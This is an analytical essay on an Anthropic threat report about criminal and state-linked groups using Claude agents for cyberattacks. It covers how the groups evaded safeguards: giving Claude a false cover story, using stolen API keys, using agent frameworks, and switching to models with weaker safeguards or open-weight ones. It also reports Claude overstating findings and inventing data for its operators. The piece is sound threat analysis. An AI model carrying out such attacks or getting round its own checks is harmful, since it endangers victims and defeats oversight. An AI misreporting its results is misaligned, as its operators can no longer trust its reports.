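Anthropic doesn't say whether the industry partners in the cyber cases included other AI companies. In a fraud case in the same report, it shared findings with other AI labs whose models the fraudsters had used. Sharing findings about cyberattackers with other labs would make it harder for the attackers to move from one company's model to another's.

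### What Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic doesn't report how it first learned of the cyber operations. In its chapter on political influence campaigns, however, it says it found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigators INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner. The cyber investigations could have started with an alert from a classifier, or a report from a victim or a partner such as Microsoft. If most of them started with outside tips, Anthropic may be missing attackers whom nobody else has noticed.

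The report also doesn't include how long each group had used Claude before Anthropic noticed. Some durations are known, but only for parts of the attacks.

| Group | Known duration | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | At least February to the end of July 2026, if Microsoft was watching the same people | When the group started using Claude and when Anthropic cut it off |
| GTG-50014 | Roughly three weeks of attacks with one stolen key | How long the affiliates used Claude in total |
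| GTG-10007 | At least one month of searching for flaws | When the search started and ended |
| GTG-50020 | About four days of attacks on AI companies | How long it had used Claude before then |
| GTG-50029 | A month, entirely on stolen keys | Whether the campaign ended because Anthropic stopped it |

The hacktivist (GTG-50029) used stolen keys for a month. This is the most informative figure because it covers the campaign's whole use of the keys. Either Anthropic didn't recognise the activity for most of that month, or it disabled some of the keys and the hacktivist continued with others.

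The Russian-linked case (GTG-20006) raises a similar question. In its July account, Microsoft called the intrusions "ongoing" and thanked Anthropic for helping with its investigation, so Anthropic evidently knew about the campaign by then. Anthropic may not yet have cut off the group's access to Claude, or it may have done so and the group continued the campaign without Claude.

The report also gives no examples of Claude refusing requests in the six cyber cases, and no refusal rate. Claude is trained to decline harmful requests, and Anthropic mentions that in the Central African case it refused a request to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Without any figures for the cyber cases, readers can't tell whether the attackers got everything they asked for or had to do some of the work without Claude. A rate alone would still be hard to interpret, because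 an attack consists of many steps and most of them can look harmless.

Anthropic also does not say whether any of the six groups came back. Its extra monitoring after the GTG-10007 bans suggests it thought this was possible.

These gaps don't show that the defences work badly, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases, and an attacker whom a classifier stopped on the first day was unlikely to be included. To judge the defences, readers would need to know how many attacks Anthropic stopped early and how many late.

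### What can a ban achieve?

A ban ends an attacker's access to Claude, but they still have the tools, notes and stolen passwords on their own machines. How much the ban hinders them depends on how quickly they can regain access.

The distillation chapter has the clearest example of an actor returning after a ban. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, the company "quickly shifted its traffic" to a second pool of accounts. Alibaba has far more money than a lone hacktivist, so this case may not show how most criminals respond. But a small group with stolen keys can have a similar supply of replacements for banned accounts.

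The earlier model of malware detection also applies to bans. Suppose Anthropic takes time T to notice an attacker, who then needs time R to get new access. The attacker can use Claude for a fraction T/(T+R) of the time. The numbers below are invented.

| Invented case | T | R | Share of time with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow detection | 30 days | 1 day | 97% |
| Fast detection | 1 hour | 1 day | 4% |
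| Fast detection, spare keys ready | 1 hour | Almost none | Nearly 100% |

In the third case, even very fast detection hardly interrupts the attacker until the spare keys run out. Faster detection does make the attacker use up the keys sooner, which adds cost or effort if they have to buy or find more.

Stolen keys are also difficult to deal with because the account belongs to a genuine customer. Banning the customer would punish the victim, and an identity check would only confirm that the customer is real. Anthropic can instead disable the key and tell its owner, but it first has to recognise that some of the requests come from someone else. Detections based on behaviour help because they can work on any key, including one Anthropic has never had reason to suspect.

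### Moving to less protected models

Even a perfect ban from Claude can't stop someone from using another company's model. The report describes one case where people switched models because of Anthropic's safeguards, though they were trying to train an AI model, not break into a network. Employees of Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, tried to collect answers from Claude Fable to improve their own model's cyber abilities. According to Anthropic, Fable's cyber safeguards made these attempts less productive, and the employees eventually gave up and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker".

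Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows their reasons. If it's right, the case is good evidence that strong safeguards can deter people, but also that protecting one model can shift misuse to another. One of the two alternatives was an older Anthropic model, so the company could have prevented part of the shift by protecting its older models better. Criminals looking for help with an attack would have the same reason to switch.

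They can also switch to an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, and a developer permanently loses that control when it publishes the weights. Developers can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often easily undo that training.

Zhipu's own GLM-5.3 is such a model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), found that the model was strong at building complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques usually got past its safeguards but failed against the protected Claude models. The researchers conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the cyber abilities available to attackers, though it can help defenders too. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge,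 because it competes with Zhipu and accuses the company of copying Claude.

The research group Epoch AI offers a more independent measure. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability. Its score was about what the best closed models (those available only through their developers) had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had tested GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model and estimated a gap of four to seven months. The two groups used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap grew.

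Epoch estimates that attackers in October could download a model about as capable as the best closed models of March or April, roughly the middle of the period in which Anthropic's cases took place. If the test scores carry over to real attacks, groups like these could now do much of the same work with a downloaded model, and no AI company could ban them. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) also found that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for a web browser in a controlled test.

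Still, these attackers used Claude even though open-weight models were available throughout that period. Perhaps they wanted the better model, or stolen keys made Claude just as cheap. As long as attackers prefer closed models, companies like Anthropic have a chance to notice them. That chance would shrink if open-weight models became good enough for most attacks, even if closed models were still better.

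### Why were Fable and Mythos absent from the cyber cases?

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on these models, possibly because their safeguards kept attackers away. It may also be that few attackers could use the models, or that the models hadn't been available long enough to appear in many investigations.

Limited access is the simpler explanation for the absence of Mythos. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Its successor, Mythos 5, wasn't available to the general public either. An ordinary criminal would have had to steal access from one of the few approved users, so the absence of Mythos would be unsurprising even if its safeguards had been weak.

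Anyone could use Fable once Anthropic released it, so its safeguards matter more. Zhipu's retreat suggests they had an effect. But Fable was probably on sale for only a small part of the period from December 2025 to August 2026. On 3 June, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was still studying its most capable model before offering it to the wider public. Vonk (2026) mentions in a blog post, *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, that the US government had Fable 5 pulled around June, and that a successor, Fable 5.1, was in use by 12 September. The post is weak evidence for the exact dates, but it is consistent with a short, interrupted initial release.

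The dates of the attacks also support this explanation. If Fable reached the public only in June, the hacktivist, who was active in spring, probably couldn't have used it, and the Russian-linked group would have had to switch models mid-campaign to use it. Fable's absence from these cases is therefore weak evidence about its safeguards.

Lack of interest is a less likely explanation, given GTG-50020's attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model.

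Anthropic's wording also leaves unclear whether it found no successful misuse of Fable or whether nobody tried to misuse it. If its safeguards blocked cyberattackers on Fable, those attackers must have tried to use it, and their attempts would normally count as malicious activity. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how many harmful cyber requests it blocked on Fable and on Opus during the same months, adjusted for each model's usage.

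For now, limited access explains most of what needs explaining about Mythos. For Fable, the short time on the market probably explains at least as much as the safeguards do.

### Changes since September

Two days after the threat report came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to the report where it lists the misuse of AI for cyberattacks among the technology's serious risks.

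On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports a pause on general releases.

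In the quoted passage, the release pause has no end date and depends on the classifiers. The same essay announced a separate delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic postponed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, explains that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Johnson confuses the two and describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release.

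Amodei's remark is an unusually direct admission that the filters weren't good enough for the next models. He didn't specify whether the problem concerned cyberattacks or another kind of misuse, and he didn't say that the filters failed in the September cases. His remark is compatible with the finding by Fasano and colleagues that simple techniques failed against Claude's safeguards, because a filter can stop simple attempts and still miss determined ones. A miss does more damage when the model is more capable.

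Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. The pause applies this argument to models that attackers can't use yet, so it would have made little difference to the groups in the September report, which used models already on sale.

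## How does the report compare with Anthropic's earlier ones?

In Anthropic's first threat report, from early 2025, attackers mostly asked Claude for help with code. By September 2026, several groups were using AI agents to attack many organisations. The use of agents has probably spread, but we can't tell from the reports by how much, because each presents a few cases that Anthropic chose, and Anthropic was also getting better at finding these attacks.

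### March 2025: help with code

The first report has March 2025 in its title but came out on 24 April. The Hacker News (2025) summarises its four cases, two of which involved hacking. In one, an attacker whom Anthropic considered sophisticated used Claude to collect leaked passwords for security cameras and find ways to try them on internet-connected devices. In the other, a novice used Claude to develop malware they couldn't have written alone.

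Anthropic didn't confirm that either attacker succeeded, according to *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn't See Coming!* (2025), a security researcher's blog post copied in the AI Incident Database. The researcher liked the report but complained that it didn't include indicators of compromise, malware code or any of the attackers' prompts. The researcher had to guess the prompts to give defenders something to search for.

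The other two cases were a recruitment scam and a commercial influence campaign with about 100 fake people on social media. Claude decided when the campaign's accounts should comment on, like or share posts, so Anthropic's first report already described it as an "orchestrator", though of social media accounts rather than a cyberattack.

### August 2025: GTG-2002 and data extortion

The main case in Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* is GTG-2002, a cybercriminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for not publishing it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

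The attacker used Claude Code at every stage. It scanned thousands of remote access systems for weaknesses, helped the attacker move through networks and collect passwords, and sorted the stolen records. It also read victims' financial data to suggest how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note for each victim. In the notes, the attacker demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though elsewhere in the report Anthropic says some demands were higher.

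Claude also disguised hacking tools and suggested new methods when security software still detected them. This is an early form of the rebuilding loop that GTG-20006 used in 2026, but Anthropic doesn't describe agents in the earlier case watching for detections and starting to rebuild the tools on their own.

The attacker gave Claude a file of preferred methods and a false explanation for the work. It is less clear how much else the attacker decided. In August, Anthropic wrote that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to steal. In November, it described the same findings as a case where humans were still closely involved and directed the operations. Both descriptions can be true if the attacker supervised closely but usually accepted Claude's suggestions. Still, Anthropic emphasised the AI's independence when the case was new, and the human's role once it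 had a more autonomous case to report. An apparent trend toward AI autonomy across these reports could therefore partly be a change in emphasis.

Anthropic also does not say whether any of the victims paid. It reports that the criminal took data from several of them, including a defence contractor and a financial institution. In its shorter summary, Anthropic (2025) says only that the criminal "targeted" the 17 organisations.

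#### The other August cases

The August report also covers a Chinese attacker who used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese organisations. The attacker appears to have broken into major telecoms companies and government databases, using Claude as an adviser and programmer.

In another case, GTG-5004, a person in the UK sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to write it without Claude. This case is clearer evidence of AI replacing skill than any in the September 2026 report, but it involves making and selling malware, not breaking into a network.

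Anthropic shared technical indicators from the GTG-2002 case with authorities and partners but didn't publish them. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) reports that the company published no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or prompts. That is nearly right, but Anthropic's full report includes the ransomware seller's website and email address.

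Anthropic disclosed more about detection in its earlier reporting than in the September 2026 report. It found both GTG-2002 and the attacker in Vietnam through "ad hoc threat hunting", which suggests that investigators went looking for them and had no automatic alarm for such attacks yet. It then built detections for this kind of activity.

### November 2025: GTG-1002 and the 80 to 90% figure

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to GTG-1002, which it calls a Chinese state-sponsored group, and a web summary with the same title states this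 with "high confidence". MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in its catalogue of attacks, is more cautious and says the group is likely connected to China.

The operators built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary security testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to other software. Most of the tools were free and public, so the operators mainly contributed the software that made them work together. That software divided an attack into small tasks, assigned them to several Claude agents and tracked progress over several days.

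A typical attack went through six stages:

1. A person chose the target and misled Claude about the purpose of the work.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems, often while doing the same at other organisations.
3. Claude looked for a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and tested whether the code would work. A person then read the findings and approved the break-in.
4. Claude collected passwords inside the network and worked out which systems they opened. A person reviewed the passwords and approved access to especially sensitive systems.
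5. Claude extracted data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. A person made the final decision about what to take.
6. Claude documented the attack. The operators then seem to have passed their access to other teams.

The approval in the fifth stage may have come after the theft. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude downloads the complete results before the person reviews them. If it downloaded them to the attackers' computer, it had already stolen the data, and the person was only deciding what to keep.

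#### What did the percentage measure?

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

| Task | Claude's time | Person's time | Person's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | About 1–14% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | About 1–14% |

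The last column is calculated from Anthropic's times. Most of its values are below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic attributes to people, so Anthropic's estimate probably measures something other than time. Anthropic based it on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but doesn't explain how it turned these into a percentage.

The word "tactical" seems to exclude choosing the targets and building the framework, which could have taken people weeks. The web summary omits the word and says AI performed 80 to 90% of "the campaign". The version with "tactical" is narrower and safer to cite.

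Anthropic argues that the speed of the requests proves the AI worked autonomously. The speed does suggest that nobody typed each request, but it doesn't show that the work was useful. The original web summary also exaggerated the speed, giving a peak of thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

#### Few successes and false reports

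Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins among GTG-1002's roughly 30 targets. If that means five, the success rate was about one in six, half that of the hacktivist GTG-50029, who got into 14 of 42. The comparison is rough because GTG-1002's targets were probably better defended. MITRE's entry could give the mistaken impression that all of GTG-1002's targets were breached, since it lists break-in and theft among the operations Claude performed "at approximately 30 entities".

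Claude also misled its operators. It sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some of what Claude did was worthless, so the 80 to 90% figure doesn't measure AI's share of the useful work.

The September 2026 report doesn't say how often Claude misled its operators, but three of the groups had ways to catch false results. GTG-10007 tested exploits in a lab, GTG-50020 retested anything that seemed to give access, and GTG-50029 checked findings from different AI models. The attackers had apparently learned to expect mistakes and automated some of the checking.

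Anthropic notified affected organisations but published no indicators of compromise, which contributed to a dispute over the evidence for the case.

### The four reports side by side

The August column covers only GTG-2002, and the March and September columns cover only the cyber cases.

| | March 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A camera hacker and a malware novice | One extortionist | A group Anthropic calls Chinese state-sponsored | Six groups, including suspected spies, criminals and a hacktivist |
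| Targets | Internet-connected devices; none known for the malware | At least 17 organisations | About 30 organisations | Often dozens of organisations per group |
| What AI did | Wrote and improved code | Helped at every stage, from scanning to ransom notes | 80–90% of the tactical work | Ranged from writing code to attacking without supervision |
| What people did | Apparently carried out any attacks | Set the methods and directed the work | Chose targets and approved major steps | Mostly chose targets and used the results |
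| Outcome | No confirmed success | Data stolen; payments unknown | A handful of break-ins | Many break-ins and several very large thefts |
| Technical evidence published | None | Almost none; indicators shared privately | None | Indicators for five of the six groups |

The biggest change is that the September 2026 report describes several unrelated groups that had agents carry out attacks, while the two previous reports each had one clear example. The range of actors grew less than the table suggests, because the August report already included suspected spies and a ransomware seller as well as the extortionist. The main additions were a hacktivist and a group linked to Russian intelligence.

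AI access also became a target. Anthropic doesn't describe GTG-2002 or GTG-1002 stealing anyone's API keys, as three of the later groups did.

The published indicators are a clear improvement, and Martin considers similar reports from OpenAI less detailed. But unlike November's report, the September one has no estimate of how much of the work people did.

### Has the November 2025 model spread to every kind of attacker?

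Anthropic writes that GTG-1002's way of working "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". That claim covers only the three classes named in the cyber part of the report: suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals who want money, and people with political motives.

The comparison also depends on how closely a group has to resemble GTG-1002. That group had a lead system that divided work among agents, memory that lasted for days, and people whose main role was to approve major steps.

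| Group | Class | Similarity to GTG-1002 | Difference or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-10007 | Suspected state-sponsored | A lead agent directed many others and kept a lasting memory | No established link to a government agency |
| GTG-20006 | Suspected state-sponsored | AI ran commands and moved through networks | People directed the break-ins more closely |
| GTG-50014 | Criminal | Agents did nearly all the work in one theft | Little information on how the agents worked together |
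| GTG-50020 | Criminal | Several agents searched for flaws and exploited them | One workflow ran without human supervision, so it went further than GTG-1002 |
| GTG-50029 | Political | One framework managed several agents | Little information on what the hacktivist approved |

Each category has at least one attacker that worked in a broadly similar way, so the claim is defensible. But the political category has only one person in it, and the best match among the suspected state groups is the one that includes two students. The cases show that all three kinds of attacker can work like this, but they don't show that it has become common among any of them. The table leaves out the fake reseller, GTG-50021.

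"Proliferated" might also suggest that others copied the Chinese group GTG-1002, but Anthropic doesn't show that anyone did. GTG-2002 was already using a coding agent throughout its attacks before Anthropic detected GTG-1002's campaign. Later groups could have had the same idea independently or downloaded a public framework such as PentAGI.

Anthropic had used more cautious language in June. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) described AI-orchestrated attacks as something the company expected "to see much more of" as agents improved. The article's data ended in March 2026, so the change in wording could reflect cases from spring and summer. It could also mean that Anthropic needed only a few examples to say the method had proliferated.

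### Real spread or better detection?

Anthropic would have found more of these attacks even if attackers hadn't changed. It discovered GTG-2002 by ad hoc hunting, then developed a classifier for that kind of activity. After GTG-1002, it improved its cyber classifiers again and began building early warning systems for autonomous attacks. By 2026 it was looking for exactly the behaviour that, according to the September report, had spread.

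The reporting period also grew. In the roughly 6.7 months between the first report and the November one, Anthropic published two cases in which an agent clearly carried out attacks. The September report came 9.9 months later and describes five groups that used AI to carry out at least some steps of an attack. The number of cases rose by 150%, but the monthly rate rose by only about 70%, from 0.3 to 0.5. With so few cases, one more or less would change these figures noticeably.

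The choice of cases makes even that rate unreliable. The November report covers one campaign and the September report covers many, and Anthropic could have left out similar attacks from either period. David Agranovich, a former US National Security Council official who now works at Google, pointed out that the public knows about the September cases only because Anthropic investigated them (Martin). The number of published cases therefore depends partly on how many investigators Anthropic has and how much it wants to disclose.

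Even so, some of the spread is probably real. Google, which doesn't depend on Anthropic's detection, has also seen attackers use public agent frameworks. Anthropic's study of banned accounts also supports this, though the same doubt about detection applies.

Anthropic could measure the spread of attacks by agents more directly by running its current detections on whatever records it still has from early 2025. If it found few such attacks that it had missed, most of the later increase would probably be real. Finding many would mean that attackers were already working this way before Anthropic knew how to look for it.

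## How far does outside evidence support the report?

Other investigators have confirmed the main events in one of the six cases, the Russian-linked campaign. Defenders can check parts of four others against technical traces that Anthropic published. Claude's role in the attacks is much harder to check, because most of the evidence is in Anthropic's own records. Security researchers complained about the same problem in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

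### The November 2025 dispute

Many critics objected that Anthropic hadn't published any indicators of compromise. The security expert Kevin Beaumont complained about this on Mastodon, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without indicators, defenders couldn't tell whether GTG-1002 had attacked them too.

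An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn wanted more than addresses. Such reports usually include recommendations, file hashes, details of phishing emails and the names of the attackers' tools, djnn said in comments quoted by the technology news site The Stack. djnn also asked how a security team could recognise an AI agent in its network, since ordinary indicators don't reveal one.

Other critics doubted how much the AI had done. Dan Tentler, a founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, he asked why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users got flattery, refusals and nonsense. Tentler seems to have misread the figure, which was Anthropic's estimate of the AI's share of the work, not of how often Claude obeyed or succeeded.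 Anthropic itself had reported that Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data.

Still, it was reasonable to doubt that Claude was reliable enough. Murray shared this doubt and suggested that Claude's false claims of success might explain why the group broke into so few of its targets. Tests from 2026 have weakened this reason for disbelief. For example, RAND's researchers had Claude Code solve hacking challenges with simple prompts. Those tests used newer models, so they show that such attacks are possible now, but not that GTG-1002 carried one out in 2025.

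Bob Rudis of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence accepted that AI speeds up attacks and probably makes them cheaper, but only for a tiny fraction of attackers, and he didn't think this changed the threat in a meaningful way (PC Gamer). The consultant Daniel Card, who called the report a marketing stunt, pointed out that many organisations still have bad passwords and unpatched servers, so attackers can beat them with simple scripts (The Stack). Both points could be right even if every detail in Anthropic's account was true.

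### Which objections did Anthropic answer?

The September report answers Beaumont's objection for five of the six groups by publishing indicators, including internet addresses, web domains, Telegram group identifiers and places where attackers sent stolen data. Anthropic also names much more of the attackers' software than it did in November, and lists in an appendix the skills the attackers wrote for their agents.

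| Objection in 2025 | What Anthropic published in September 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| No indicators | Indicators for five groups | Any for GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group |
| Unnamed tools | Names of malware, scanners and attack frameworks | The security products in which GTG-10007 found flaws |
| No help in recognising an AI agent | Descriptions of the agents' workflows | A dependable way to tell an agent from a person or a script |
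| No proof of AI's share of the work | Descriptions of AI's role, without a percentage | Logs that an outsider has examined |

Indicators are little help in answering Tentler. If the freight company finds one of the published addresses in its records, it learns that an attacker probably connected to its network, and it may be able to work out what they took. But the connection would look much the same whether a person, an ordinary script or Claude had chosen the commands.

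The indicators also become less useful over time. When the report came out in September, a company that keeps its records for 90 days could search back only to mid-June, but some of the attacks happened months earlier. ReversingLabs points out that file hashes go out of date even faster if attackers rebuild their malware automatically.

Anthropic has good reasons not to publish full logs, which could expose victims' data and teach other criminals. It could let an independent investigator read the logs in confidence and publish conclusions, but the September report doesn't mention such a review.

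Outsiders can sometimes detect AI use without such logs. In October 2025, the security company Volexity assessed with high confidence that a group believed to be linked to China was using language models (The Stack). It pointed to the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and to decisions that made no sense, but cautioned that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. This method may reveal AI use, but it's unlikely to show which model the attackers used or how much of the work it did.

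### Which claims have outside support?

The table sorts the main claims by the best support available outside Anthropic. "Checkable" means that someone with the right records could test the claim, whether or not anyone has.

| Claim | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 attacked hotel Wi-Fi users and used device code phishing | Confirmed by another party | Microsoft saw both, and ReliaQuest saw the hotel attacks |
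| GTG-20006 is linked to Midnight Blizzard | Another party's assessment | Anthropic relies on public reporting, mainly Microsoft's |
| AI supported much of that campaign | Partly confirmed | Microsoft agrees, but worked with Anthropic |
| AI agents rebuilt the group's malware when security products detected it | Anthropic's records alone | Other companies' samples fit the claim but can't show that AI was responsible |
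| GTG-50014, GTG-50020, GTG-50021 and GTG-50029 used particular servers, accounts or domains | Checkable | Anthropic published indicators |
| Agents did nearly all the work in a theft affecting roughly 200 organisations | Anthropic's records alone | Anthropic doesn't name the provider or its customers |
| GTG-10007 found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month | Anthropic's records alone | Anthropic published neither indicators nor product names |
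| Attackers didn't use Fable or Mythos for malicious cyber activity | Anthropic's records alone | Only Anthropic can search the relevant use of its models |

Outside evidence best supports the report's claims about what happened to victims. It gives much weaker support to Anthropic's main finding, that AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations. The Russian-linked case is only a partial exception, because Microsoft doesn't name the AI model.

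GTG-10007 has the weakest support of the six, which matters because the case is Anthropic's main example of AI finding new flaws.

Victims could confirm more of the claims. For example, the software provider in the 34-hour case could compare its records with Anthropic's and say how many customers lost data. Its records would also show whether the commands came faster than a person could type. If they did, that would support the claim about automation, but the records probably wouldn't show how often an operator gave the agents new instructions.

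### How did people react to the September report?

The September report doesn't seem to have caused a dispute like the one in 2025. Martin writes that security experts largely applauded it, but quotes only one, David Agranovich. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) calls the report the company's most detailed account of how people misused Claude.

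Martin's main reservation is the lack of figures on the scale of misuse. Anthropic had partly addressed this in June with its study of 832 banned accounts, an average of 16 a week. That isn't a full count, and one attacker may have had several accounts, so readers still can't work out how many people use Claude for cyberattacks. Anthropic worked with the telecoms company Verizon to include some of the results in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, but this doesn't mean that Verizon checked Anthropic's records.

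In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs (2026) quotes an unnamed X user who complained that Anthropic makes claims nobody can verify and that the media repeat them uncritically. The complaint is fair for much of what Anthropic says about Claude's role, but too sweeping for the Russian-linked campaign. Combs also mentions unattributed accusations that AI companies spread panic to show off their models.

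No prominent security researcher seems to have publicly challenged the report's cyber cases the way Beaumont and Tentler challenged Anthropic's claims in 2025. Garrity and Schneier questioned other Anthropic numbers in 2026, but those were about flaws that its Mythos model found in open-source software. Perhaps the indicators and Microsoft's earlier account made the September report more convincing, or experts no longer found such attacks surprising. The lack of criticism doesn't confirm the report, since most of the people who praised it couldn't have checked the logs.

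#### Will companies keep publishing?

Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team before moving to Google, was more worried that press stories about what criminals did with Claude might leave out that Anthropic had found and stopped them. Agranovich warned that companies will stop sharing such information if nobody encourages or requires them to (Martin).

The concern is reasonable. A company that never looks for misuse has no cases to report, so if journalists and customers judge AI companies by the number of cases they disclose, the company that investigates most will look the least safe. Agranovich has a stake in this, though, since Google also publishes reports on the misuse of its models.

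*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, published by the research and advisory company Forrester before the September report came out, argues that dismissing AI companies' reports as hype is harmful, because only those companies can see how attackers use their models. It blames the security community's distrust partly on security companies that reveal their own breaches only when forced.

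But Forrester also calls the reports marketing. A lack of trust discourages businesses from buying AI, so an AI company benefits from showing that it detected an attack, stopped it and improved its safeguards. The information can still be useful to defenders. Anthropic's unique view of its own service makes the reports worth reading, but it also makes their mistakes hard for outsiders to correct, so it isn't a reason to accept every claim.

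### What does Anthropic gain or lose?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to Anthropic's November 2025 report by accusing the company of scaring people with dubious studies "so that open source models are regulated out of existence". When Senator Chris Murphy expressed alarm about the attack described in the report, LeCun replied that Murphy was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control (The Stack). LeCun also had a competing interest, because Meta had released open-weight models that such regulation could have restricted.

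The same suspicion could apply to the September report. Amodei cited it two days later in an essay calling for slower AI progress, and stories of powerful agents can promote Anthropic's products as well as its policy views. Such motives give Anthropic a reason to select dramatic cases and emphasise AI's role, but they don't show that the company invented anything.

Anthropic also has reasons to play down the harm. The report connects Claude with stolen identity records, extortion and a doxxing site, which could put off customers or prompt lawsuits. It also reveals that an attacker used stolen keys to run a campaign for a month. Anthropic's opposing interests don't simply cancel out, because they affect different claims.

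Admissions that make Claude look weak or Anthropic look slow are the easiest to believe, since the company gains little from them. Examples are the month of stolen access and Claude's false reports to its operators in 2025. The claim that agents did nearly all the work in a large theft is harder to judge, because it embarrasses Anthropic but also makes the agents look impressive.

Claims that make Anthropic's technology look powerful and its safeguards look effective deserve the most caution. A good example is the claim that no cyberattackers used Fable or Mythos, especially when Anthropic mentions safeguards in the same sentence.

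An earlier claim about Claude shows why outside checks matter. In 2024, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, said in a post that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that, in Clinton's example, Opus appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix (The Stack). Clinton then said the post was for a non-expert audience. Heelan could find the problem because the example was public, but most of the evidence in the September report is not public.

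### Do other companies describe the same change?

Google's findings match the report most closely. Its investigators independently described agents stealing thousands of credentials in under six hours, attackers using public agent frameworks, and later an intrusion system that ran without human involvement. Microsoft's *Threat intelligence* page also lists a case of "agentic-driven" attacks on its Azure cloud service. The attackers used compromised service principals (identities that programs use to sign in) to explore victims' systems, obtain credentials and delete resources. These cases support Anthropic's claim that agents now carry out real attacks, but don't confirm its account of any particular group.

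OpenAI has described a smaller effect. In October 2025, it reported that attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster and weren't gaining new offensive abilities from its models (OpenAI, 2025). It had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including ones involved in hacking, scams and influence campaigns, and found no evidence of new tactics in the cyber cases.

The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Anthropic found familiar techniques too, but it stresses the labour that AI saves. OpenAI's findings also predate most of the attacks in the September report.

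OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, describes attackers typically combining AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes using several AI models. But the table of contents of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists scams, covert influence operations and a case of "virtual targeting", and has no heading for network break-ins. A modest role for AI in these cases is therefore little evidence about its role in stealing a database.

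OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree on what comes next. OpenAI wrote in its April 2026 cybersecurity action plan that advanced AI with cyber abilities would "almost certainly" become available worldwide. It called democratic countries' lead temporary and wanted them to use that lead to build lasting defences.

### What do governments say?

The most direct government warning came on 22 June 2026, before Anthropic's report, when the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) forecast rapid change within months. They wrote that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats, but would also improve defence over time. CyberScoop reports that the agencies expected hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 to become broadly available within the year, despite AI companies' efforts to restrict them.

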